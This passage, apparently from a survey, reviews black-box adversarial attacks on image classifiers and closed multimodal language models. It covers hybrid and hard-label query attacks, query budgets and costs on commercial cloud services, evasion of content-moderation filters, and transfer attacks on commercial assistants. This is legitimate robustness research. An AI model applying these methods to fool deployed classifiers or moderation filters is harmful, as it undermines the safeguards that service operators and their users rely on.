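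In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood and colleagues give another reason: decision-based attacks may do badly when the target's answers are random. According to earlier work they cite, adding even a little random noise to the input may be enough to stop such attacks. This is plausible because the halving search assumes that the same picture always gets the same label, and near the boundary a little noise can change the label and send the search the wrong way. As with the mixed attack, repeating each query would help, but the attack would then need more queries.

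By the paper's own classification, though, only four of the nine defences randomise the input: BaRT, Odds, ComDefend and the distribution classifier. The argument is no reason to skip the other five, or the undefended networks. Mahmood and colleagues also note that Tramèr and colleagues suggested an attacker who queries the network might do well against k-WTA, and that nobody had followed this up.

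BUZz is the most important omission, because the low success rates of attacks against it are the main result of the 2019 paper. A decision-based attacker could treat the null label as a failure and search for the far edge of the null region, where a wrong class begins. If that edge is usually more than 0.05 away, the defence holds. The synthetic-model attacks can't show whether it is, since they may fail only because the synthetic model is a bad copy of the target.

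### Combining a synthetic model with queries on each picture

A hybrid attack uses a synthetic model to decide where to spend queries. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* tested three ways of doing this:

- start the search from an adversarial example that failed to transfer, instead of from the original picture;
- use the answers collected during the search to retrain the synthetic models;
- use the synthetic models' gradients to guide the search.

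Only the first was generally useful. The attacker makes an adversarial example on several local models and submits it. If it works, the attack has used only one query. If not, a score-based attack continues from that example, staying within the permitted distance of the original picture. All the attacks below used a bound of 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacks on ordinary networks were targeted, and those on the adversarially trained network were untargeted.

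| Target | Score-based attack | Transfer alone | Search from original | Search from failed example | Queries per success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 92.9% | 98.2% | 1,203 → 276 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | AutoZOOM | 10.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% | 2,632 → 2,532 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | NES | 3.4% | 100% | 100% | 18,797 → 14,430 |

Only part of the saving on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network came from examples that transferred at once. Among the pictures that needed a search, the average fell from 2,143 queries to 781. On ImageNet almost nothing transferred, but the failed examples were still better places to start the search.

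The local models hardly helped against the adversarially trained network, because they were ordinary networks with different weaknesses. When Suya and colleagues replaced them with two adversarially trained ones, the success rate of transfer alone rose to 40.7% and the AutoZOOM attack needed about a fifth fewer queries. A hybrid attacker therefore has to guess what kind of network the target is, as a pure attacker does, but a wrong guess leads to extra queries rather than a failed attack.

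Djilani and colleagues describe two other hybrids that learn where to search. BASES adjusts the weight of each synthetic model according to the target's answers. TREMBA trains a generator on synthetic models and then searches among the generator's inputs. TREMBA fooled a ResNet-34 on every ImageNet picture with 27 queries on average. P-RGF, which mixes a synthetic model's gradient into its estimate, needed 328 in the same paper's tests.

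All these attacks use scores, so they don't show what the mixed attacker could do. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* only predicts that its approach would also help an attacker who sees only labels.

### Hybrids that need only labels

The hard-label attacks of 2025 use a local model's gradients to guide the attack on the target. Suya and colleagues dropped this idea in 2019 after finding that the gradients of local and target models were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity close to zero. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all random directions are also almost at right angles to the target's gradient, so a local model's gradient can guide the attack poorly and still work better than a random direction.

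Ma and colleagues work out how good it has to be. Their attack, Prior-OPT, adds directions from $s$ synthetic models to the random ones. With $\alpha_i$ for the cosine similarity between the $i$-th model's direction and the true gradient, and $d$ for the number of pixel values, it improves on Sign-OPT's estimate when roughly

$$\sum_{i=1}^{s} \alpha_i^2 > \frac{2s}{\pi d}$$

For one synthetic model and a CIFAR-10 picture, with $d = 3{,}072$, a similarity of about 0.014 is enough, which is about what a random direction has on average.

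The attack also measures how useful each direction is before relying on it. It uses extra queries to measure the exact change in distance for the synthetic models' directions, but finds only the sign of the change for the random ones, so a misleading model gets little weight. According to Ma and colleagues, earlier hard-label hybrids set this weight by trial and error.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, added momentum, so that the attack estimates the gradient at the point where it is heading. They call the plain version ARS-OPT and the version with synthetic models PARS-OPT. One of their targets was CLIP, a large network that OpenAI trained on pictures with captions. The synthetic models were a ResNet-50 and ConViT, which is partly a transformer. These are untargeted success rates, for changes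 of about 8 levels out of 255 in a typical pixel value:

| Attack | Synthetic models | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | None | 15.2% | 19.4% |
| ARS-OPT | None | 16.2% | 30.7% |
| PARS-OPT | ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 65.8% |
| PARS-OPT | ConViT | 43.3% | 69.1% |
| PARS-OPT | Both | 48.7% | 78.8% |

With both models, the attack does better after 2,000 queries than the plain version does after 10,000.

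The choice of synthetic model matters here too. When Ma and colleagues attacked a Swin Transformer with 10,000 queries, the average straight-line size of the change was 9.90 without a synthetic model and 9.63 with a ResNet-50, so the convolutional network barely helped. Adding ConViT reduced the average to 4.90, and using five models reduced it to 2.58.

Targeted attacks are an exception. Xu and colleagues got their best targeted results on ImageNet from a version without synthetic models, which searches a smaller space of coarser changes. After 10,000 queries against the Swin Transformer, its average change was 8.31, compared with 9.83 when they added both synthetic models. This is probably because networks differ so much in which wrong classes they predict, as Liu and colleagues had found. When the search direction doesn't lead to the target class in the synthetic model, Ma and colleagues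 have to pick a substitute class for that model.

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes a growing body of work that adds prior knowledge from synthetic models or generators to query attacks. It criticizes many of these methods for needing extra training before they can start.

### A better use of the same access

The mixed attacker can train any number of synthetic models on the training data and query the classifier for the label of any input, which is all a hard-label hybrid attack needs. The published mixed attack is therefore not the best use of this access. Mixed access still includes everything the pure and oracle-based attackers have, so the best attack that uses it is at least as strong as theirs.

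A rough calculation suggests that an attacker could fool the classifier more often than the mixed attack does, with fewer queries. With MIM, the pure attack fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on 616 of 1,000 pictures, and the mixed attack on 741. Suppose an attacker makes no queries for training, submits the 1,000 pure examples and runs RayS on the 384 that fail. At 748 queries each, the total is about 288,000 queries, well below the 400,000 that the mixed attack uses for training alone. Even if RayS failed on a tenth of the remaining pictures, the attacker would succeed on about 96% of the 1,000. The pictures on which the pure attack fails may be harder than average, so RayS could need more queries than this.

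For 100,000 pictures, the same approach would take almost 29 million queries, while the mixed attack would need about 500,000. The published mixed attack still makes sense for someone who has many pictures to alter, or who can query the target freely for a while and then loses access.

### When can success rates be compared?

Most of these figures come from different papers, and Mahmood and Rathbun propose a simple check before comparing them. They describe what counts as a success by three switches, $[w_c, w_q, w_\epsilon]$, each 0 or 1. If an attack turns $x$ into $x'$ with $q'$ queries, it succeeds when

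$$\big(F(x') \neq y \ \text{or}\ w_c = 0\big), \quad w_q\,(q - q') \geq 0 \quad \text{and} \quad w_\epsilon \|x' - x\|_p \leq \epsilon$$

The switches determine whether the label must be wrong, whether the attack must stay within $q$ queries per picture, and whether the change must stay within $\epsilon$. Setting a switch to zero turns off its condition.

Their example is a pair of attacks on Inception v3. Square Attack reports a success rate of 92.2%, and ZO-ADMM reports 100% (98% in their own table). The higher rate doesn't show that ZO-ADMM is stronger, because its switches are $[1, 0, 0]$ and those of Square Attack are $[1, 0, 1]$, so only Square Attack worked under a size limit. GeoDA and qFool, two decision-based attacks, have switches $[0, 1, 0]$. Their papers report the median size of the change after a fixed number of queries instead of a success rate.

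Two attacks can be compared directly only if they have the same switches, norm, value of $\epsilon$ and target network. RayS and the mixed attack both have switches $[1, 0, 1]$, but their CIFAR-10 results come from separate papers. The difference between 99.8% and 74% is large enough that RayS is probably stronger, but how much stronger is uncertain until someone runs both on the same ResNet56 with the same bound.

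The switches also leave out what the attacker started with. They omit the training data and, because the limit $q$ applies to each picture, the 400,000 queries used to train the mixed attacker's synthetic model. In their survey, Suya and colleagues ask researchers to give every attack in a comparison the same access. When they gave Square Attack its rival's surrogate models, a published ranking of the two attacks was reversed.

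They also object to giving every attack the same number of steps, because a real attacker cares about time and can usually run a faster attack for more steps. In one targeted test, the success rate of an FGSM variant rose from below 20% to nearly 80% with enough steps, and it still finished sooner than 40 steps of a slower attack. But more steps don't always help. Against an adversarially trained network, the success rate peaked at about ten steps.

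On CIFAR-10, the targeted mixed attack succeeded 22.3% of the time with MIM, while the local models in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* reached 63.6% by transfer alone. The gap is odd because both attacks had the same bound of 0.05, and *Hybrid Batch Attacks* used no queries for training and aimed for the least likely class. The number of steps may be part of the reason. The mixed attack ran MIM for ten steps on one synthetic model, while *Hybrid Batch Attacks* ran PGD for 100 steps on three small networks together. Its target, a DenseNet, may also have been easier to fool than the mixed attack's ResNet56, although their accuracies were close (93.1% and 92.8%).

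## Do real attackers have the training data and the queries?

Few real attackers have both the training data and query access. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who build AI systems what outsiders could access. Only 2.6% described a system that kept its model private but let outsiders see the training data, submit inputs and read outputs, which is the access the full mixed attack needs. The researchers conclude that research is often "too generous" to attackers.

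That criticism clearly applies to the mixed attack, which assumes the attacker has the entire training set and unlimited queries. A company that took its own photographs and charges for every label offers neither. If hardly anyone can run the attack, it is fair to ask whether stopping it justifies losing 17 points of accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, as BUZz-8 does.

### Reasons to assume a strong attacker anyway

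Mahmood and colleagues (2019) reply that training data is often public. This is true of CIFAR-10 but much less so of industry data. In the survey, 71.6% of respondents said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said it was public.

About 17% of the respondents with closed data had taken more than half of it from public sources, so an outsider who guesses the source can download much of the same material. Nearly half of all respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models, and an attacker may be able to start from the same model.

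Another reply is based on the rule from cryptography that security should depend only on a secret key, which here is the classifier's parameters. The rule doesn't settle whether training data is part of the design or part of the key, but training data would make a poor key. A defender can replace a leaked key in seconds, but replacing 50,000 leaked photographs means collecting new ones and retraining the classifier.

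If a classifier survives the best possible attack by a strong attacker, it will also survive weaker attackers of the same kind, because the strong attacker can do anything they can. The most common defence of generous assumptions relies on this reasoning. But a test measures only one particular attack, which may be far from the best.

Against BUZz-8, for example, the pure attack did slightly better than the mixed one. A tester who ran only the mixed attack, because it assumes a more capable attacker, would have understated what an attacker without queries can do. Testers should also run the attacks that assume less capable attackers and report the highest success rate.

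A classifier that withstands one kind of attack may still fail against another. Mahmood and colleagues stress in *Beware the Black-Box* that surviving white-box attacks doesn't guarantee surviving black-box ones. Likewise, a good result against the mixed attack is little evidence that a classifier will withstand RayS, which searches for the decision boundary directly.

Generous assumptions about the attacker can also make a classifier look less secure than it is in practice. On CIFAR-10, the mixed attack succeeded about three times as often with all the training data as with 1% of it. A company that keeps its training data private could reasonably accept a classifier that fails against the mixed attack with all the data.

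### Which systems face which attacker?

Grosse and colleagues list the combinations of access that respondents reported most often. The shares don't add up to 100% because about a quarter of respondents skipped at least one relevant question.

| What outsiders can access | Share of respondents | Closest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 32.8% | Oracle-based |
| Nothing | 25.1% | None |
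| Inputs only | 7.4% | Pure, but without the target's data |
| Training data, inputs and outputs | 2.6% | Mixed |
| Model, inputs and outputs | 1.8% | White-box |
| Everything | 1.8% | White-box |

A paid labelling service that doesn't disclose its training data belongs in the first row, so the oracle-based attacker is the most realistic of the three. This attacker still needs seed data or a generator, but a few suitable pictures are usually easy to find.

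The pure attack applies when a model's owner trained it on a public dataset but hides its outputs from outsiders, as with a filter inside a company's network. An attacker can send the filter a picture but never sees the label. This combination was too rare for the list, which leaves out anything below 1.5%. Owners more often hide both the outputs and the data. The attacker then has to collect similar pictures, as Jalwana and colleagues did, and accept a somewhat weaker attack.

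Services built on public data face the mixed attacker, and so do products that run on the customer's own hardware. Suya and colleagues give the example of an encrypted model in a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the parameters even from the computer's owner. The owner can query such a model as often as they like without paying or being monitored. If the model was trained on a public dataset, the owner meets the assumptions of the full mixed attack exactly.

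The survey dates from the spring and summer of 2023 and covers all kinds of AI systems, not only image classifiers. Its percentages are best read as a rough guide to what is common and what is rare.

Respondents also said how many queries they allowed:

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
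| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |

At most 17% of respondents would let an outsider collect the 400,000 labels that the mixed attack uses on CIFAR-10. That is more than a third of those who allow any queries. At least 24% of the systems would allow the 800 queries that Papernot and colleagues needed against Amazon's digit classifier. Grosse and colleagues point out that most of the query attacks they looked at need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and that few companies set their limit in that range. Companies tend to allow either a handful of queries or an unlimited number.

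### What would 400,000 labels cost?

*Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) lists what five companies charged for their image services. The last two columns show what the mixed attack on CIFAR-10 and 10 million labels would each cost at those 2019 prices. Ten million labels is roughly the minimum for the same four rounds on ImageNet.

| Service | Price per 1,000 queries | 400,000 labels | 10 million labels |
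|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | $0.17 | $68 | $1,700 |
| Alibaba | $0.27 | $108 | $2,700 |
| Amazon (AWS) | $1.00 | $400 | $10,000 |
| Microsoft Azure | $1.00 | $400 | $10,000 |
| Google | $1.50 | $600 | $15,000 |

Even at ten times these prices, the smaller attack would cost at most $6,000. That cost would stop a curious student, but not someone who expects to profit from getting thousands of pictures past a filter. Against a defence that randomises its answers, submitting every picture nine times would raise Google's charge for CIFAR-10 from $600 to $5,400. RayS, at 748 queries per picture, would cost about $1.12 a picture, so an attacker with only a few pictures to alter would save money by attacking the service directly.

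The calculation covers only the price. These services would be poor targets for an attack with CIFAR-10 pictures, because they are designed for much larger ones. A synthetic model would learn little from answers like those Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) report in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. When they submitted a handwritten zero to Amazon's service, it returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", but not the digit.

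Time can be a bigger obstacle than money. Suya and colleagues name rate limits, cost and the wish to avoid suspicion as the main practical constraints on queries. Collecting 400,000 labels takes about 11 hours at ten queries per second but 400 days at 1,000 queries per day, long enough that the owner may well have retrained the classifier. Mao and colleagues cite Amazon's statement that its service keeps learning from new pictures. A slow attacker would then train the synthetic model on a mixture of answers from old and new versions of the classifier.

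The target's owner can also detect the mixed attack easily, because its first 50,000 queries are exact copies of the target's training pictures, and the owner can check for matches. The attacker can avoid this with little loss by keeping the true labels for those pictures instead of querying the target, since the target would label most of them the same way.

The other 350,000 queries are harder to spot. A defence such as Blacklight might detect that many are variants of the same original, but the variants differ a good deal, and the attacker can submit them days apart or from different accounts. A search like RayS should be much easier to detect, because it sends hundreds of versions of a single picture.

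### Tests on commercial image services

Laboratory success rates don't carry over well to commercial services. Mao and colleagues attacked the image services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba with adversarial examples from their own synthetic models, which they trained on about 5,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes. They tried 180 combinations of synthetic model, training method and attack on the same 200 pictures. They had none of the services' training data and used no queries to train the synthetic models, so this attacker is weaker than the pure one.

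The table compares the average result for ResNet synthetic models with two alternatives. For the noise, the researchers randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1, redrawing the noise up to 1,000 times until the picture fooled a synthetic model. The last column adds up the effects in their regression for VGG synthetic models, so it is an estimate, not a direct measurement, of what a well-chosen attack achieves.

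| Service | Average attack | Random noise | FGSM on VGG-16, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% | 45% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% | 42% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 16.5% | 29% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% | 30% |

In the laboratory, the pure attack with MIM fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network 61.6% of the time with changes of at most 0.05. Many of the attacks on the commercial services did much worse, even though they could make changes twice as large. Part of the gap comes from averaging over poor choices, such as C&W, which barely transfers in the laboratory either. But even the best estimate for the commercial services is well below 61.6%.

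Most surprisingly, random noise beat the average attack on all four services. Mao and colleagues found that success correlated strongly (above 0.8) with the total straight-line size of the change, and noise that moves every pixel value by the full amount is as large as the bound permits. When an attack does no better than noise of the same size, its success shows that the service is fragile but is no evidence that the synthetic model resembles the target.

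The rates are somewhat uncertain. A commercial service returns several labels from a huge vocabulary, so the researchers had to decide by hand which ones matched each class. They counted an attack as successful if no matching label scored above a cutoff, which was 50% for Google and Amazon but 10% for Baidu and Alibaba. They also calculated the rates over all the pictures they sent, which may include some that a service would have got wrong without the attack. They warn against using the results to rank the services.

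Some laboratory findings held up better than the success rates. FGSM again transferred better than PGD, and PGD better than C&W. But no family of synthetic models was always best, and simpler models were not reliably better than complex ones. Pre-training the synthetic model on ImageNet slightly weakened untargeted attacks and strengthened targeted ones. Targeted attacks rarely transferred, as the service gave the same wrong label as the synthetic model for only 3% to 10% of the pictures.

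The attacks by Mao and colleagues succeeded far less often than the 2016 attacks on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which were much easier targets. Mao and colleagues attacked the companies' ready-made services, whose training data and designs were unknown.

An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change has an easier job. Li and colleagues tested services that screen pictures for violence, pornography or politicians. Crude edits, such as adding noise, removing the colour or changing the brightness, got past the filters nearly 100% of the time. The edits are visible, but a person can still tell what the picture shows, which may be all that someone posting banned material wants. The researchers also developed attacks that search using at most a few thousand queries, and they ran every experiment within the companies' free quotas. None of this required training data or a synthetic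 model, so a filter can withstand the mixed attack and still be easy to evade.

### Large models that describe pictures

The newest targets are multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text and produce text. Attackers can't see the parameters or training data of the closed commercial ones, so they develop their attacks on open image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. Many multimodal models contain an encoder similar to CLIP, which probably explains why these attacks transfer to the closed models.

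The attacker picks a source picture $x$ and a target picture $x_{\text{target}}$, and makes the source look like the target to several encoders at once. If $h_m$ is the output of encoder $m$ and $d_m$ measures the difference between two outputs, the attack solves

$$\min_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le 16/255} \; \sum_{m} d_m\big(h_m(x + \eta),\, h_m(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

This attack needs neither the commercial model's training data nor any queries to it. It is closest to the pure attack, but it uses public encoders instead of a synthetic model trained on the original data.

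Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, ran such an attack with five open models, including three versions of CLIP. They match small regions of the two pictures as well as the pictures as a whole, and vary the brightness and colour during the attack so that the result depends less on any one encoder. In August 2026 they tested it on five commercial models, with 1,000 pairs of pictures, and compared it with two earlier attacks:

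| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

These are targeted attacks, which in 2016 hardly ever transferred from a single network. But the test is also looser than requiring matching class labels. The commercial model describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and another model, GPT-4o, scores how similar the descriptions are. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a success, so the descriptions only need to have roughly the same subject.

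The choice of encoders matters as much here as the choice of synthetic model does for ordinary classifiers. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used three versions of CLIP as encoders, and their attack succeeded 44.5% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6. With one version, the rates fell to 6% and 23%. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before it answered barely changed the success rate, which was 46.1%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts what the model perceives, which later reasoning can't repair.

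Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered pictures and captions, then asked models whether each picture matched its caption. The attack succeeded 72.8% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and 34.6% on GPT-5 Nano. For Claude, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that the success rate of its attack rose from 69.2% on version 4.6 to 76.5% on version 4.7.

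Cleaning up the picture before giving it to the model helps somewhat. Jia and colleagues tried six such defences on six slightly older commercial models. ComDefend, one of the nine defences in *Beware the Black-Box*, cut the attack's average success rate from 85.5% to 61.8%, and the best of the six cut it to 58.7%. These figures come from only 100 pairs of pictures per model. On 1,000 pairs, the same attack without a defence succeeded 75.0% of the time, compared with 85.5% on the smaller sample.

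The attacks on multimodal models weaken the objection that researchers assume attackers have too much, because an attacker with no training data and no queries can already mislead some of the best-known commercial models more than half the time. But these results don't show whether the mixed attacker's training data and queries would make the attack any stronger. Collecting 400,000 free-text answers and training an encoder on them would be very different from copying a ten-class classifier.

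### What should a test report state?

A success rate means little without a description of the attacker. An evaluator should state at least:

- what share of the original training data the attacker had, and whether the pictures were the target's own or only similar ones;
- how many queries the attacker made, with separate counts for training the synthetic model and for working on individual pictures, and whether the target returned hard labels, null labels or scores;
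- the architecture, number and pre-training of the synthetic models;
- the attack method, its number of steps and the limit on changes, along with the result for random noise of the same size;
- the number of pictures, and whether the count leaves out those that the target got wrong before the attack;
- for a commercial service, the version and date, and how the evaluator decided that an answer was wrong. Even the two papers on describing pictures differ slightly, since Jia and colleagues count a similarity of exactly 0.5 as a success and Yuan and colleagues don't.

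In their poster, besides comparing attacks by running time, Suya and colleagues recommend harder tests, such as targeted attacks and attacks on robust models, because untargeted attacks on ordinary classifiers are mostly a solved problem.

A report can state most of this in a few lines. For the main CIFAR-10 result, it could read: "The attacker had all 50,000 training pictures and obtained 400,000 hard labels from the target. They trained one network with four convolutional layers and ran MIM on it for ten steps, with a limit of 0.05 and no further queries. The attack fooled an undefended ResNet56 on 741 of 1,000 test pictures that it had classified correctly. When the attacker trained on the true labels instead and made no queries, the same attack fooled it on 616."
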